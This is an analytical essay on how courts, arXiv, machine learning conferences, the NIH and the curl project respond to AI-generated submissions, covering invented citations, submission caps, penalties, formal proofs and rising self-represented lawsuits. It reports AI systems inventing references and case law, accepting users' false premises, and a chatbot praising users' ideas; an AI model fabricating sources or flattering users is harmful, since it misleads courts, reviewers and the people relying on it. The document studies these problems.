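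AI companies could also share the cost by offering a guarantee. Suppose a company promises to cover the $6,500 loss whenever its product puts a fabricated citation in a brief. The promise would cost the company $65 per brief if this happens in one brief in 100, and $6.50 if it happens in one in 1,000. Lawyers could then learn something about a product's reliability from its price. The company should cover only part of the loss, though, because a lawyer with a full guarantee would have little reason to look up the cited cases.

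The person who submits the material still has to check the facts of the dispute. A developer can't tell whether a father left a threatening message or whether a witness remembers an accident correctly. A lawyer also has to judge whether a real precedent supports her argument, because that depends on evidence and earlier rulings that the AI system may not have had access to. Because some fakes carry no mark, a parent may still need the original phone to prove that a recording is genuine.

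## What have journals, funders and software projects done about floods of AI submissions?

Journals, research funders and software projects face much the same problem as courts, and they have tried remedies that judges have barely used. Some limit how much one person can submit. Others ban certain kinds of paper, suspend careless authors or have stopped paying for submissions. Nobody designed these rules as experiments, so there is little evidence of how well they work, but it is fairly clear whom each one burdens.

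### arXiv's four new rules

arXiv is a free website where scientists post papers, usually before peer review. Volunteer moderators check that each paper meets basic standards, but they don't review its findings. Monthly submissions doubled in the eight years to September 2024, then doubled again in two years to 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026) in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. That month's papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

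In October 2025, arXiv's computer science section stopped taking review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review (*Attention Authors*, 2025). AI can write a passable survey in minutes, because a survey needs no new results. The rule moved the checking from arXiv's volunteers to those at journals and conferences. It also keeps good surveys off arXiv for months while they go through peer review.

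In January 2026 arXiv began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author. Gault (2026) reports that an academic email address had been enough until then. Paul Ginsparg, arXiv's founder, had told the research institute Data & Society that the surge in submissions came mainly from new submitters. Some were padding their CVs, while others believed a chatbot that had praised their ideas. An endorser can stop some of these papers early, but a capable outsider may not know anyone to ask.

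Under the third rule, announced in May 2026, authors face a year's suspension if a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check AI output, such as an invented reference or a leftover chatbot instruction to fill in the real numbers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said such evidence means "we can't trust anything in the paper", according to 404 Media. A section chair must confirm each suspension and authors can appeal, The Next Web reports. Afterwards, arXiv may accept only peer-reviewed work from them, typically until they have submitted three such papers. It usually holds all co-authors responsible if they agreed to be listed, according to CERN Courier (2026).

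#### How many papers would qualify for a suspension?

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv and three other collections. Some genuine references match no known work because they are oddly formatted or cite obscure sources, so the researchers used the share of unmatched references from before chatbots as a baseline and counted only the excess. They estimate that papers added to the four collections in 2025 contained about 147,000 invented references.

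In August 2025, only 0.39% of references on arXiv were invented, but that came to about 3,350. If each affected paper had one or two, arXiv would have had grounds to suspend authors because of 1,700 to 3,400 papers from that month alone. Its volunteers could hardly confirm so many cases. Moderators rejected papers with invented references more often than others, but an estimated 79% of the invented references got through. Research integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale.

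The study also casts some doubt on Dietterich's reasoning. Papers in which at least half the references were unmatched hardly became more common. Most of the growth came from papers with a few bad references among many real ones, which suggests that ordinary authors accepted an AI system's suggestions without looking them up. A single invented reference is good evidence that nobody checked it, but much weaker evidence that the experiment is wrong.

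These papers also came from less experienced researchers. On arXiv, their senior authors had published 62% fewer earlier papers than senior authors on comparable papers, and about a third had published none. A year's suspension is a serious loss for a young researcher who needs to publish, but it hardly matters to someone who wanted one paper for a job application.

#### The cap and its first month

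Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions per calendar month and three papers under consideration at once. Dietterich said a fairly small share of authors were sending many poor papers, which delayed everyone else's by days or weeks. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools.

In October arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions, about 4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The cap may have prevented a bigger rise, and one month is too short to judge it. But if much of the growth still comes from new people with one or two papers each, as Ginsparg found in 2025, a limit of two won't stop it. The number of submissions is also a poor measure of the cap's success, because its purpose was to save moderators' time. Waiting times and support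 tickets would be better measures.

The limit applies only to the person who uploads the paper, not to co-authors. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round it by taking turns to upload. The biologist Prachee Avasthi (2026) points out that a paper mill, a business that produces bogus papers for sale, can do the same. She thinks the limit will mostly hurt people like a student posting several thesis chapters, or a lab that finishes three papers at once after two years' work. Rejected papers count towards the limit, so one mistaken rejection uses up half of an author's monthly allowance.

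Avasthi would prefer a fast lane for papers that come with their raw data, code and a record of how the authors used AI. Honest researchers already have these materials, and faking them convincingly is harder than faking prose. This is a good idea if software reruns the analysis. If moderators only check that the files are there, a forger can have an AI system generate the data too.

### Conferences that reject papers over one reference

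Machine learning conferences have penalised invented references more consistently than arXiv has. ICLR, one of the largest, warned that it would reject papers whose authors used AI extensively without disclosing it (ICLR, 2025). It also rejected every paper with a confirmed invented reference. At least three people looked at each flagged paper, and authors could appeal (ICLR, 2026). Human review and appeals protect honest authors against software errors, but the organisers had to do much of the checking themselves.

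The computational linguistics conference ACL also had good reason to act. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined every paper from three major conferences in the field in 2024 and 2025 and found nearly 300 with at least one invented reference, half of them from the most recent conference.

ACL's 2026 organisers used software to check the final versions of accepted papers, had experts confirm the results, and rejected more than 100, according to an ACL statement. If three reviewers had spent four hours on each, more than 1,200 hours of reviewing would have been wasted. ACL later decided that the papers must go through the normal resubmission process, so other reviewers may have to read them again. The organisers said they could use an automated system at that stage because the papers no longer had to be anonymous. A conference that ran its own citation checker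 could check papers on the day they were submitted, before anyone reviewed them.

Researchers disagree about whether one bad reference should disqualify a paper. An independent analysis found at least 53 accepted papers with invented references at another conference, NeurIPS 2025. In a blog post, *machine learning research is not serious research*, Jessica (2026) asks whether organisers should retract such papers or let authors correct them, and what a fake reference implies about the rest of the work. Automatic rejection gives authors a strong reason to check their references, which takes little effort, but it also keeps sound research from readers who did nothing wrong. Giving authors a short deadline at submission to correct their references, and rejecting papers that miss it, would keep most of the incentive and lose fewer good papers.

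ICML, another machine learning conference, has a 2026 rule aimed at authors who submit many small variations on one idea. Authors must cite and discuss their other related submissions in each paper, and violations can lead to the rejection of all of them. An author with two related papers has to write two such discussions, while an author with ten has to write 90, nine in each paper. The rule therefore adds very little work for ordinary authors and steadily more for prolific ones, without setting a fixed limit on submissions. An AI system could draft the 90 discussions, but reviewers could then see how little the papers differ.

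NeurIPS banned AI writing from its 2026 track for position papers. Authors could use AI in their research and for copy-editing and similar changes, but they had to attest that people had written the paper itself. The organisers then ran the submissions through a commercial AI detector. NeurIPS reported that they decided to reject 178 papers, or 18.4%, and asked for evidence of substantial human work on another 123. Many authors had either ignored the rule or understood it differently, so the attestation wasn't enough to enforce it.

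The ban saves reviewers from reading a lot of text that no person wrote. But it judges papers by how they were written, so it excludes a carefully checked argument if AI helped to phrase it, while still allowing careless work written without AI.

### Cheaper checks and shared checks

Ma, whose paper appeared in the same NeurIPS track, objects to relying on more reviewers because adding people doesn't reduce the work of checking each paper. Ma instead proposes blueprints, which are diagrams linking a paper's claims to its evidence. A reviewer can attach a "risk" to any claim in a blueprint, and the author has to answer it. Software can warn about obvious gaps, such as a claim marked as supported but linked to no evidence.

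Ma accepts that an author could hide the hard part of an argument in one vague box. Journals might also demand blueprints but still have reviewers read everything, which would add work for authors without saving anyone time. Ma has built a prototype but hasn't yet tested whether it reduces checking time. The simplest test would be to give reviewers papers with planted errors, attach blueprints to half of them, and count the errors reviewers find per hour.

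Zong and Zhang (2026) argue in *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* that the current system wastes the checking researchers already do. One researcher may check a key step in a proof, another may run the code, and a reading group may notice an unfair comparison, but the results stay in private notes. Zong and Zhang propose a shared system that makes each check a public record tied to a specific claim in a specific version of the paper.

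The records would have eight levels. The lowest would be a note that a paper is relevant, the middle levels would include checking one step and running the code, and the highest would include repeating the study with new data and using the result successfully. This would stop twenty quick endorsements from outweighing one thorough audit. Contributors would record their own view before seeing anyone else's, because people tend to go along with others. The administrators would verify everyone's identity, but contributors could publish under a pseudonym.

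The system would also suggest what to check next. Zong and Zhang's illustrative score for a task is

priority ∝ (fit × uncertainty × value × neglectedness × independence × marginal gain) ÷ expected cost.

Fit is how well the checker's skills suit the task, and marginal gain is how much a check of that depth would add. Because the score is a product of these terms, a claim that is certain or unimportant scores low however neglected it is. The independence term lowers the score of a checker from the author's own lab.

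Suppose 50 readers would each spend two hours checking the same step. If the first spends another hour writing up the result and half of the others rely on it, those readers save 49 hours in total. The first reader gets none of that benefit, which is why Zong and Zhang want these records to count as citable work. But rewarding records gives people a reason to have AI produce them in bulk. Zong and Zhang recognise this danger and suggest discouraging mass submissions and labelling unchecked papers "no qualified evaluation recorded". The system would probably work best for influential papers with many expert readers. It would help less with the thousands of papers that hardly anyone reads, which make up most of a moderator's problem.

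### The NIH's limit of six applications

Since September 25, 2025, the US National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American medical research, has limited each principal investigator to six applications per calendar year. Its notice *Supporting Fairness and Originality in NIH Research Applications* (2025) describes investigators who had submitted more than 40 applications in a single round, some possibly written with AI. If three reviewers read each application, 40 applications require 120 reviews and six require 18.

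The NIH cap is harder to evade than arXiv's because an application counts against every principal investigator on it, whoever submits it. This also makes the cap harsher on collaborators, since a specialist who is a principal investigator on six colleagues' applications cannot submit one of her own. Further applications for a rejected project also count toward the cap.

The agency noted that few investigators submit more than six applications a year, so the cap doesn't affect most of them. How much it hurts the rest depends on their odds of success. If each application independently has a 20% chance, six applications give a 74% chance of at least one grant. At 10%, the chance falls to 47%, and a good scientist has more reason to want to submit a seventh. The cap's effect on the number of applications would be hard to measure, because it began days before a long government shutdown and in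 a year of cancelled grants.

The same notice bars applications that AI has "substantially developed". If the NIH discovers this after awarding a grant, it can end the grant or refer the case for a misconduct investigation. Unlike the cap, this rule depends on recognising AI writing, and an investigator who drafted a sound proposal with AI has reason not to disclose it.

### curl stops paying for bug reports

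curl is free software for transferring data, and a huge number of devices and apps depend on it. From 2019 the project paid people who reported security flaws. By the time the scheme closed, it had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws, according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), a post by its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg. He wrote that more than 15% of reports used to be genuine, but that the share fell below 5% in 2025 as people sent in convincing AI-written accounts of flaws that didn't exist.

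If three people each spend an hour on every report, the team spends about 20 person-hours per genuine flaw when 15% of reports are valid, and 60 when 5% are. The average reward was about $1,150, so even a report with a 1% chance of being right had an expected reward of more than $11, and it cost the sender only a few cents to generate.

Stenberg ended the payments at the end of January 2026. Anyone could still report a flaw, but researchers who spent days finding a real one were no longer paid for it. A refundable deposit, discussed earlier, would have kept the reward and charged only for bad reports, but a volunteer project would have had to collect money from people around the world and handle disputes over refunds.

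In April 2026 Stenberg said that worthless reports had become less common, but that many good ones were arriving and he was spending hours a day on them. This change is at least as likely to be due to better AI models as to the missing reward.

### Correct reports are work too

None of the rules against careless submissions can solve the problem Stenberg later complained about. Anthropic's Project Glasswing has used a model with strong hacking skills to look for flaws in widely used software. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws, and 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Only about 4% of the total were marked as fixed, though some of the 4,866 may be recent, and maintainers may have fixed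 some without the ledger showing it.

A maintainer who receives a correct report still has to reproduce the flaw, judge its severity, and write a fix that doesn't break anything else. If each report took four hours, 4,866 reports would take almost 19,500 hours, or about 11 years of full-time work for one person. Penalties don't help here, because the finder has done nothing wrong. A cap on submissions might delay the report of a flaw that criminals could find with similar tools.

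The person who finds a flaw can reduce the maintainer's work, though, by including a tested repair and an input that crashes the program, which the maintainer can run in seconds. Someone still has to decide whether to accept the repair, but reading 20 changed lines is much quicker than starting from a description. It is reasonable to expect a large AI company that reports thousands of flaws to do this, and perhaps to pay maintainers for their time. A lone user who notices something odd should be able to report it without a repair.

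### Proof that a computer can check

Mathematicians and some programmers can go further and attach a complete proof, written in a formal language in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program called a proof checker then tests each step and rejects the proof if any fails.

Finding such a proof can take years because the producer has to search among a huge number of possible steps. Checking it usually takes a computer seconds or minutes, since the steps are already there. The recipient doesn't need to understand the proof or trust its author, whether human or AI. If a careless producer submits a thousand bad proofs, the recipient loses only some computer time. The producer's work is itself the evidence the recipient needs, unlike the work of solving puzzles in Dwork and Naor's email scheme.

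For most software, a proof of correctness used to require too much work from the producer. Proving the core of the seL4 operating system correct took about 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had written checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. In some cases, Claude first repaired bugs it had found.

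A person still has to judge whether the proof is about the right property. One of the 123 results, about a library for RISC-V chips, shows that certain test programs, which run one task at a time, can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The result doesn't cover larger inputs or programs that run several tasks at once, and a library without memory errors can still give wrong answers.

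A simpler example is a program that sorts a list of names. If someone proved only that its output is always in alphabetical order, the checker would accept the proof even if the program deleted every name, because an empty list is in order. The statement being proved also has to include the condition that the output contains the same names as the input. The recipient has to read this statement carefully, but it is often far shorter than the program or the proof, so she has much less to check.

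Translation from ordinary language causes similar trouble in mathematics. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue in *Navier–Stokes lost in translation* (2026) that when AI translates a proof into the formal language Lean and the checker accepts it, the original proof may still be wrong, because the checker has tested only the translation, which may differ from what the author wrote.

Most science can't supply this kind of proof. As Ma observes, Lean either verifies a step or doesn't, while no such test exists for a claim about patients or economies. An author can still attach data and code, which let others confirm the calculations but don't show that she collected the data honestly.

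### What each rule costs an honest submitter

| Instrument | Example | What a careful person loses | How a careless person can get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | arXiv, NIH | Good work above the limit | Submit through colleagues |
| Ban on a kind of material | arXiv's rule on surveys, NeurIPS position papers | Months of waiting, or a sound paper that AI helped to write | Disguise the material |
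| Penalty for a proven error | arXiv suspensions, ICLR and ACL rejections | Little, unless a co-author was careless or the recipient makes a mistake | Remove the obvious traces |
| Reputation | arXiv endorsement | Nothing if established, perhaps everything if unknown | Find a lenient endorser |
| End of payment | curl | The reward | No need, since there is nothing to gain |
| Attached proof | Checkable proofs, inputs that crash a program | The cost of producing the proof | Prove something that doesn't matter |

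Penalties burden careful people least, provided the recipient can easily confirm an error, such as an invented reference. They do little about papers that are merely thin or pointless, because such papers contain no single error to prove. Submission caps work better against those papers, and a high cap affects few people. Getting an endorsement takes almost no effort for insiders, who usually design the rules, but can be the hardest requirement of all for a newcomer to meet.

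Requiring proof with a submission works best for honest people where AI has made the proof easy to produce. Where it is still hard to produce, a recipient could make it optional and offer something in return. For example, arXiv could exempt papers from its monthly cap when a computer can check the main theorem or rerun the main analysis. A careful, prolific author could then post ten papers a month without taking much more of the moderators' time. The NIH couldn't do the same, because a grant application describes work that nobody has done yet.

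## Do these duties keep out people who use AI properly?

These duties can keep out people who use AI properly, although nobody has measured how many. Checking citations costs little for a lawyer with a good database, but someone without one may have to spend more than the case is worth. Proving that a recording is genuine can cost even more. The people most likely to give up are often those AI has helped most, because they couldn't have written a complaint without it.

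### Who finds checking hardest

Court opinions belong to the public, but reading them isn't always free. Liu and colleagues report that the US federal courts' records system charges by the page and that commercial services routinely charge up to $100 per query. At that price, looking up twenty cases could cost $2,000. Free databases hold many opinions, but they have gaps and often lack the official page numbers.

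People without lawyers may also get worse answers from a chatbot. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) suggests that everyday wording and popular misconceptions about the law make a model more likely to invent information. For example, a tenant who wrongly believes that every landlord must give 60 days' notice may ask for cases that say so, and the model may accept the premise and invent them. This is plausible, but the paper assumes it rather than measuring it.

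Lawyers in small firms can usually pay for a database but may have nobody to share the checking with. Pfefferkorn points out that they were struggling with heavy caseloads and too little support long before AI, which is also why AI tools appeal to them.

Writing in a second language is another reason to use AI. A software engineering manager named Zhong and his son used it to draft lawsuits about the treatment of Asian American applicants. According to Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Zhong called AI "a game changer" for people like him, who speak English as a second language and have no legal training.

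### The rise in suits without lawyers

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) gives the case counts behind the rise to 16.8% mentioned earlier. Excluding prisoner cases and mass litigation, US federal courts received about 23,200 civil cases a year involving a self-represented person between fiscal years 2005 and 2022, and 41,490 in fiscal 2025. The 2026 figure had reached 29,323 by May, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026). If that covers eight months, the yearly pace is about 44,000.

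Almost all the growth came from people starting lawsuits. Self-represented plaintiffs brought about 19,700 cases a year from 2015 to 2022 and 39,167 in 2025, while the number of cases with only a self-represented defendant fell. The growth was greatest in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where much of the early work is writing a clear account of the facts. Patent and securities cases hardly changed.

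To look for AI-generated text more directly, Shah and Levy ran a commercial detector on 1,600 randomly chosen complaints, some of them by lawyers. The detector flagged one of the 800 filed from 2019 to 2022, 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026.

They don't claim to have proved that AI caused the rise, since everyone gained access to chatbots at about the same time. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that economic hardship fits the figures at least as well. Filings began to rise in 2021, household debt grew, and people who fall behind on their debts get sued and can't afford lawyers. But those people are defendants, and the growth was among plaintiffs. The paper also suggests, more convincingly, that some people may have sued because no federal agency would do it for them. Agencies cut back their enforcement of consumer and civil rights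 law in 2025, the year with the largest jump.

The response also warns that AI detectors are unreliable, partly because they make errors with second-language writers. The warning is fair in general, but one false alarm in 800 older complaints suggests that such errors didn't cause the rise.

Figures from other countries are less informative about AI. Australia's Federal Court assigned judges 861 proceedings brought by self-represented people in fiscal 2025–26, up from 477 a year earlier, but its figures don't link the increase to AI, according to EconoTimes' *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants* (2026).

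### Did the extra suits have merit?

Self-represented plaintiffs lost 96% of the time from 1998 to 2017, before chatbots existed, according to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. The question is therefore whether the new cases are weaker than the old ones.

Shah and Levy found little change in outcomes among cases that ended within 180 days. Judges dismissed about 60% of them before chatbots and 63% afterwards. Settlements rose from about 20% to 23%, outright losses fell from 19% to 13%, and wins stayed below 1%. Because there were far more cases, settlements per quarter rose from about 390 to over 900 and dismissals from about 1,200 to over 2,500, or roughly five extra dismissals for every two extra settlements. Some of those settlements probably gave people money they deserved, but a defendant may also settle a weak case because fighting it would cost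 more.

In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) scored 12,842 complaints by self-represented litigants in two broad areas, one of them civil rights, on three signs of AI drafting: sentences of similar length, words that AI overuses, and a varied vocabulary. He used complaints from before ChatGPT to set a threshold score. Among complaints written without a court form, the share above the threshold was 13.9 percentage points higher after ChatGPT's release than before.

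The flagged complaints cited more law, with about 6.0 citations per thousand words against 4.4 in the others. But among cases that had ended, judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged ones and 53.6% of the rest. The study can't show whether flagged complaints win less often, because only 47 of them had a clear judgment, and plaintiffs won three of those.

The higher dismissal rate doesn't mean that AI damaged good cases. People may turn to AI after lawyers have refused a weak claim, and some of the flagged complaints were surely written without AI. Many people in the flagged group might not have sued without AI, and for them a 39% chance of avoiding dismissal is better than none. But Cohen-Sasson doesn't count settlements and voluntary withdrawals as dismissals, so a person can avoid dismissal and still get nothing.

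It is also unclear how much of the benefit goes to poor people. The share of self-represented plaintiffs who had the court fee waived fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. But the number of suits grew by more than half, so the number with a waiver still rose by about 30%.

The added work for courts is easier to see. Shah and Levy report that by the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases averaged 23.3 entries in the court's record in their first 180 days, up from 16.9 before chatbots. Because the number of cases also grew, total entries per court rose by 158%. Cases with lawyers on both sides also produced more entries, rising from an average of 18.2 to 22.5. Judges still closed self-represented cases about as quickly as before.

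Neither study measured how many of these complaints contained invented cases, or how many people a checking duty would have deterred. Researchers could examine whether self-represented filings in Florida fell relative to those in similar states after Florida's certification rule took effect in June 2026.

### How courts treat people without lawyers

Most courts start with a warning. The 50 newest entries in a January 2026 copy of Charlotin's database include 30 self-represented filers. Half of them received a warning, and courts had ordered only two to pay anything. New York's state judges have also avoided big fines for non-lawyers, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026).

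In *Jones v. Kankakee County Sheriff's Department* (Scudder, 2026), Solomon Jones, who was suing local authorities over his arrests and had no lawyer, attributed invented quotations to two real cases. He denied using AI, and the judges of the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, didn't believe him. They still imposed no penalty, because they had no reason to think he knew the quotations were false or had the training and resources to check them. Judge Michael Scudder wrote that the law expects a different inquiry from people without lawyers, but that they too must read their filings and take reasonable care.

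The appeals court also sent Jones's case back to the trial court so it could resume. The trial judge had put it on hold because of a state prosecution, which had since ended in Jones's acquittal. A rule that automatically ended any appeal with a fake quotation would have left the case on hold for reasons unrelated to his claim.

Three months later, a trial judge in the same region penalized Ifeoma Obi for repeated fabrications. Obi had received no penalty for a brief with at least 17, but she then filed a motion with 13 more and attributed to the judge's earlier order a sentence that wasn't in it. In *Obi v. Cook County* (2026), Judge Virginia Kendall of the Northern District of Illinois threw out the motion and wrote that Obi had "exhausted that leniency". The order sets the penalty at $9,750 in its body but $5,000 in its conclusion.

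Canadian courts have been less willing to let a first offence pass with a warning. In Quebec, 74-year-old Jean Laprade used AI to defend himself against two aviation companies. *AI in the Courtroom* (Petit, 2025) counts eight invented citations in his submissions. Laprade apologised for the errors and said he couldn't have defended himself without AI, according to Irish Legal News' *Quebec judge fines septuagenarian for using AI in submissions*. Justice Luc Morin accepted that Laprade had done his best, but called his conduct "highly reprehensible", as the Canadian radio station CKOM reported, and ordered him to pay C$5,000.

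Other Quebec penalties have been smaller. One court set a penalty of C$750, taking into account that the person had no lawyer and didn't understand the tool's limits, according to Robinson Sheppard Shapiro's *not so intelligent*. Schmitz (2026), in *Quebec Appeal Court dings family self-rep $1K plus costs*, reports that in August 2026 the province's appeal court ordered a man to pay his ex-wife C$1,000 and her legal costs for "deliberate" use of fake cases. That total may well exceed Laprade's penalty, but it goes to the ex-wife, who had to answer the fake cases.

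The most severe result was in Nova Scotia, where a man blamed AI for misleading filings and offered to replace them with certified transcripts. The judge still dismissed the man's appeal, partly because of his long record of unsuccessful litigation, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Nova Scotia court tosses out self-represented litigant’s appeal*.

In *Taiwo v Homelets of Bath*, England's High Court said that fake authorities are as unacceptable from people without lawyers as from lawyers, though the sanction need not be the same, according to CMS's *Taiwo v Homelets of Bath Ltd*. The claimant still had to pay 75% of the defendants' reasonable costs, as reported in Leathes Prior's *The case of the fake cases*. When a former restaurateur submitted unchecked AI documents to a tax tribunal, the judge expressed sympathy and spared him a contempt charge but dismissed his appeal, according to City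 AM's *Tax judge criticises ‘fabricated AI cases’ cited in appeal against HMRC*.

### The argument over leniency

The argument against leniency is that somebody else pays for the unchecked work. In Oklahoma, Oscar Brownfield filed a motion that accused his employer's lawyers of making false claims and itself cited fictitious cases. The employer, a school district, asked for $7,000 for the time spent on the motion, and the judge fined Brownfield $500, according to Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* (2026). If the $7,000 was accurate, the district bore at least $6,500 of that cost.

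Mr Justice Kimblin, an English High Court judge, also said that AI-derived arguments from people without lawyers were contributing to an unsustainable growth in challenges to public bodies, according to Local Government Lawyer's *High Court Judge raises concerns over litigants in person*. In 65% of recent Canadian family cases, at least one party had no lawyer at some point, according to Canadian Lawyer's *GenAI is changing how self-represented parties engage with Canada’s courts*. If courts exempted everyone without a lawyer from checking AI output, a duty on lawyers would leave much of the problem unaddressed.

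Liu and colleagues warn that people without lawyers may stop using AI if penalties keep rising while its output stays difficult to check. The Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman asks how the rules can be balanced against access to justice (Sookman (2026), in *Here is a speech I prepared for the JusticeNet Advisory Board Meeting*).

Fines are a poor tool here. Someone who couldn't pay the $405 fee for filing a federal case can't pay a $5,000 fine either, while a careful person with modest savings may hear of such a fine and not file. Courts have cheaper options that work regardless of income. They can ignore any argument that relies on a fake case and decide the rest, as a Michigan court did in one of Charlotin's January entries. In another entry, a Montana court ordered the filer to supply a hard copy of every authority he cited, which makes a second fabrication difficult without ending his case.

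### What honest disclosure costs

People who tell others that they used AI tend to lose their trust, however well they used it. In 13 experiments, Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, found that people trusted someone less if that person disclosed using AI than if they disclosed nothing. Trust fell further when somebody else exposed the AI use. Judges may react differently to a brief they can check, but a disclosure rule still puts the person who obeys it at risk of losing trust.

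Suppose a careful filer has a claim worth $10,000, and disclosing AI use lowers her chance of winning by three percentage points. Disclosure therefore costs her $300 on average. If she says nothing, the court has a 2% chance of finding out, because her filing contains no fake cases. The penalty for hiding AI use would have to exceed $15,000 to make disclosure the better choice. For a careless filer with the same claim, whose fake cases create a 30% chance of exposure, the penalty would only have to exceed $1,000. So the rule gives people who check their work the least reason to disclose, and those who disclose anyway are worse off for it.

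Without disclosure, readers may guess whether a writer used AI, as the judges did in *Jones*. They suspected AI mainly because the brief contained invented quotations, but they also noted that it was "very cleanly and professionally formatted", which they rarely see from people without lawyers. If judges treat neatness as suspicious, a litigant who worked hard on a brief, or had a friend correct her English, could face questions that a messier writer would not.

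### A genuine recording and an expert's bill

Recordings create a bigger problem because no free lookup can show whether they are real. Suppose a tenant has a genuine voicemail in which her landlord promises to return $6,000. The voicemail raises her chance of winning from 30% to 80%, so it is worth $3,000 to her. If the court demands a forensic report and an analyst charges $5,000, like the expert in the earlier example, she is better off leaving the voicemail out. A company with $100,000 at stake would gain $50,000 from the same kind of recording, so it would pay for the report.

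At those odds, the report is worth buying only for claims above $10,000. Even for a larger claim, a person with $2,000 in the bank can't afford it, however strong her case.

Draft Rule 901(c) would spare her the expense unless the landlord first produced evidence of fabrication. In the earlier custody example, opponents could produce such evidence against 5% of genuine messages. If each challenge led to a $5,000 report, the average cost would be $250 per genuine message, but one person in twenty would have to pay the full $5,000. She might satisfy the judge with her phone instead, but her landlord could hire his own analyst to raise doubts. Judges should therefore accept cheap proof where they can.

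### Remedies and who pays for them

Courts could scale the duty to the filer's expertise and to what is at stake. A lawyer would have to read every case she cites, while a self-represented person would only have to confirm that each case exists, which takes 40 minutes for twenty citations at two minutes each. The opponent and the court would then have to find any misread cases, at up to $400 each for the reading time assumed earlier. For a routine request that nobody opposes, a court could reasonably expect less of everyone.

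An even less burdensome version is to tell people they needn't cite cases at all. Federal judges already read self-represented filings generously, and the courts publish standard complaint forms for many common disputes. Someone who uses a form to describe what happened, and leaves the precedents to the judge, can't cite a fake one. The judge's staff would have to find the relevant law, but they often do that already when the filer has no legal training.

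Careful people who miss an error benefit from a chance to correct it before any penalty. The automatic warning described earlier would give them that chance for about $2 per brief plus the filer's time. If the opponent finds the fakes first, the opponent has already spent money searching for them. A court could then ask a first-time filer to repay that cost, perhaps $600 in instalments, without adding a fine.

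Forgiving first offences has a drawback, though. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, 79% of the flagged complaints came from people with no earlier suit in the data. Tougher treatment of repeat offenders will miss most of these people, so courts need to reach people before they file.

Free public citation checkers could do that. Canada is better placed to offer them because CanLII, a free non-profit database, covers judgments from all Canadian courts and is nearly complete after 2001. Liu and colleagues quote a Canadian tribunal that expected a litigant to do "a simple search on CanLII", which American judges can't fairly expect everywhere. If each of the 41,490 self-represented cases in fiscal 2025 produced five briefs, checking them at $2 per brief would cost the federal courts about $415,000 a year. That is small for a court system, but filling the gaps in free case law would cost more.

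The tools also need to improve. When Liu and colleagues planted errors in extracts from real briefs, the coding agent Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, found 63% of them, and 76% of its warnings were right. GPT-5 in the researchers' own system found 84%, but only 41% of its warnings were right. Both had to check quotations and holdings too, which is harder than looking up case names. People without a paid database can't easily confirm that a warning is a false alarm, so a court librarian or clerk should do it for them. If the software and a librarian cut the checking to two hours for the tenant with the $800 claim, the work would take $50 worth of her time instead of $1,000, and filing would be worthwhile.

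A court could appoint one neutral expert to examine disputed recordings. US federal judges can already do this, and in most civil cases they decide how the parties share the fee. In the custody example, opponents challenged 105 of 1,000 messages under the draft rule. Examining all 105 at $5,000 each would cost $525,000. If checking the original phones and phone company records first resolved two-thirds of the disputes, the bill would fall to $175,000. If neither parent could pay, the public would have to, and the court could recover the money from anyone it found to have forged a recording. A single expert costs less than two opposing ones, but a mistake would be harder to notice.

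The least burdensome remedy is to punish false content regardless of the tool that produced it. Courts can do this under their existing powers, as the Fifth Circuit noted in Hersh's case. This rule adds no paperwork, removes the penalty for honest disclosure, and makes AI detectors irrelevant.

Such a rule could still be too harsh if courts applied it to every mistake. Scudder observed that people without lawyers have always misstated the law, and that judges usually overlook these errors when nobody meant to mislead them. A strict rule against all false statements would punish people for them. Courts could avoid this by limiting the rule to cases and quotations that don't exist, which a filer can check for without legal training if she can open the case for free.
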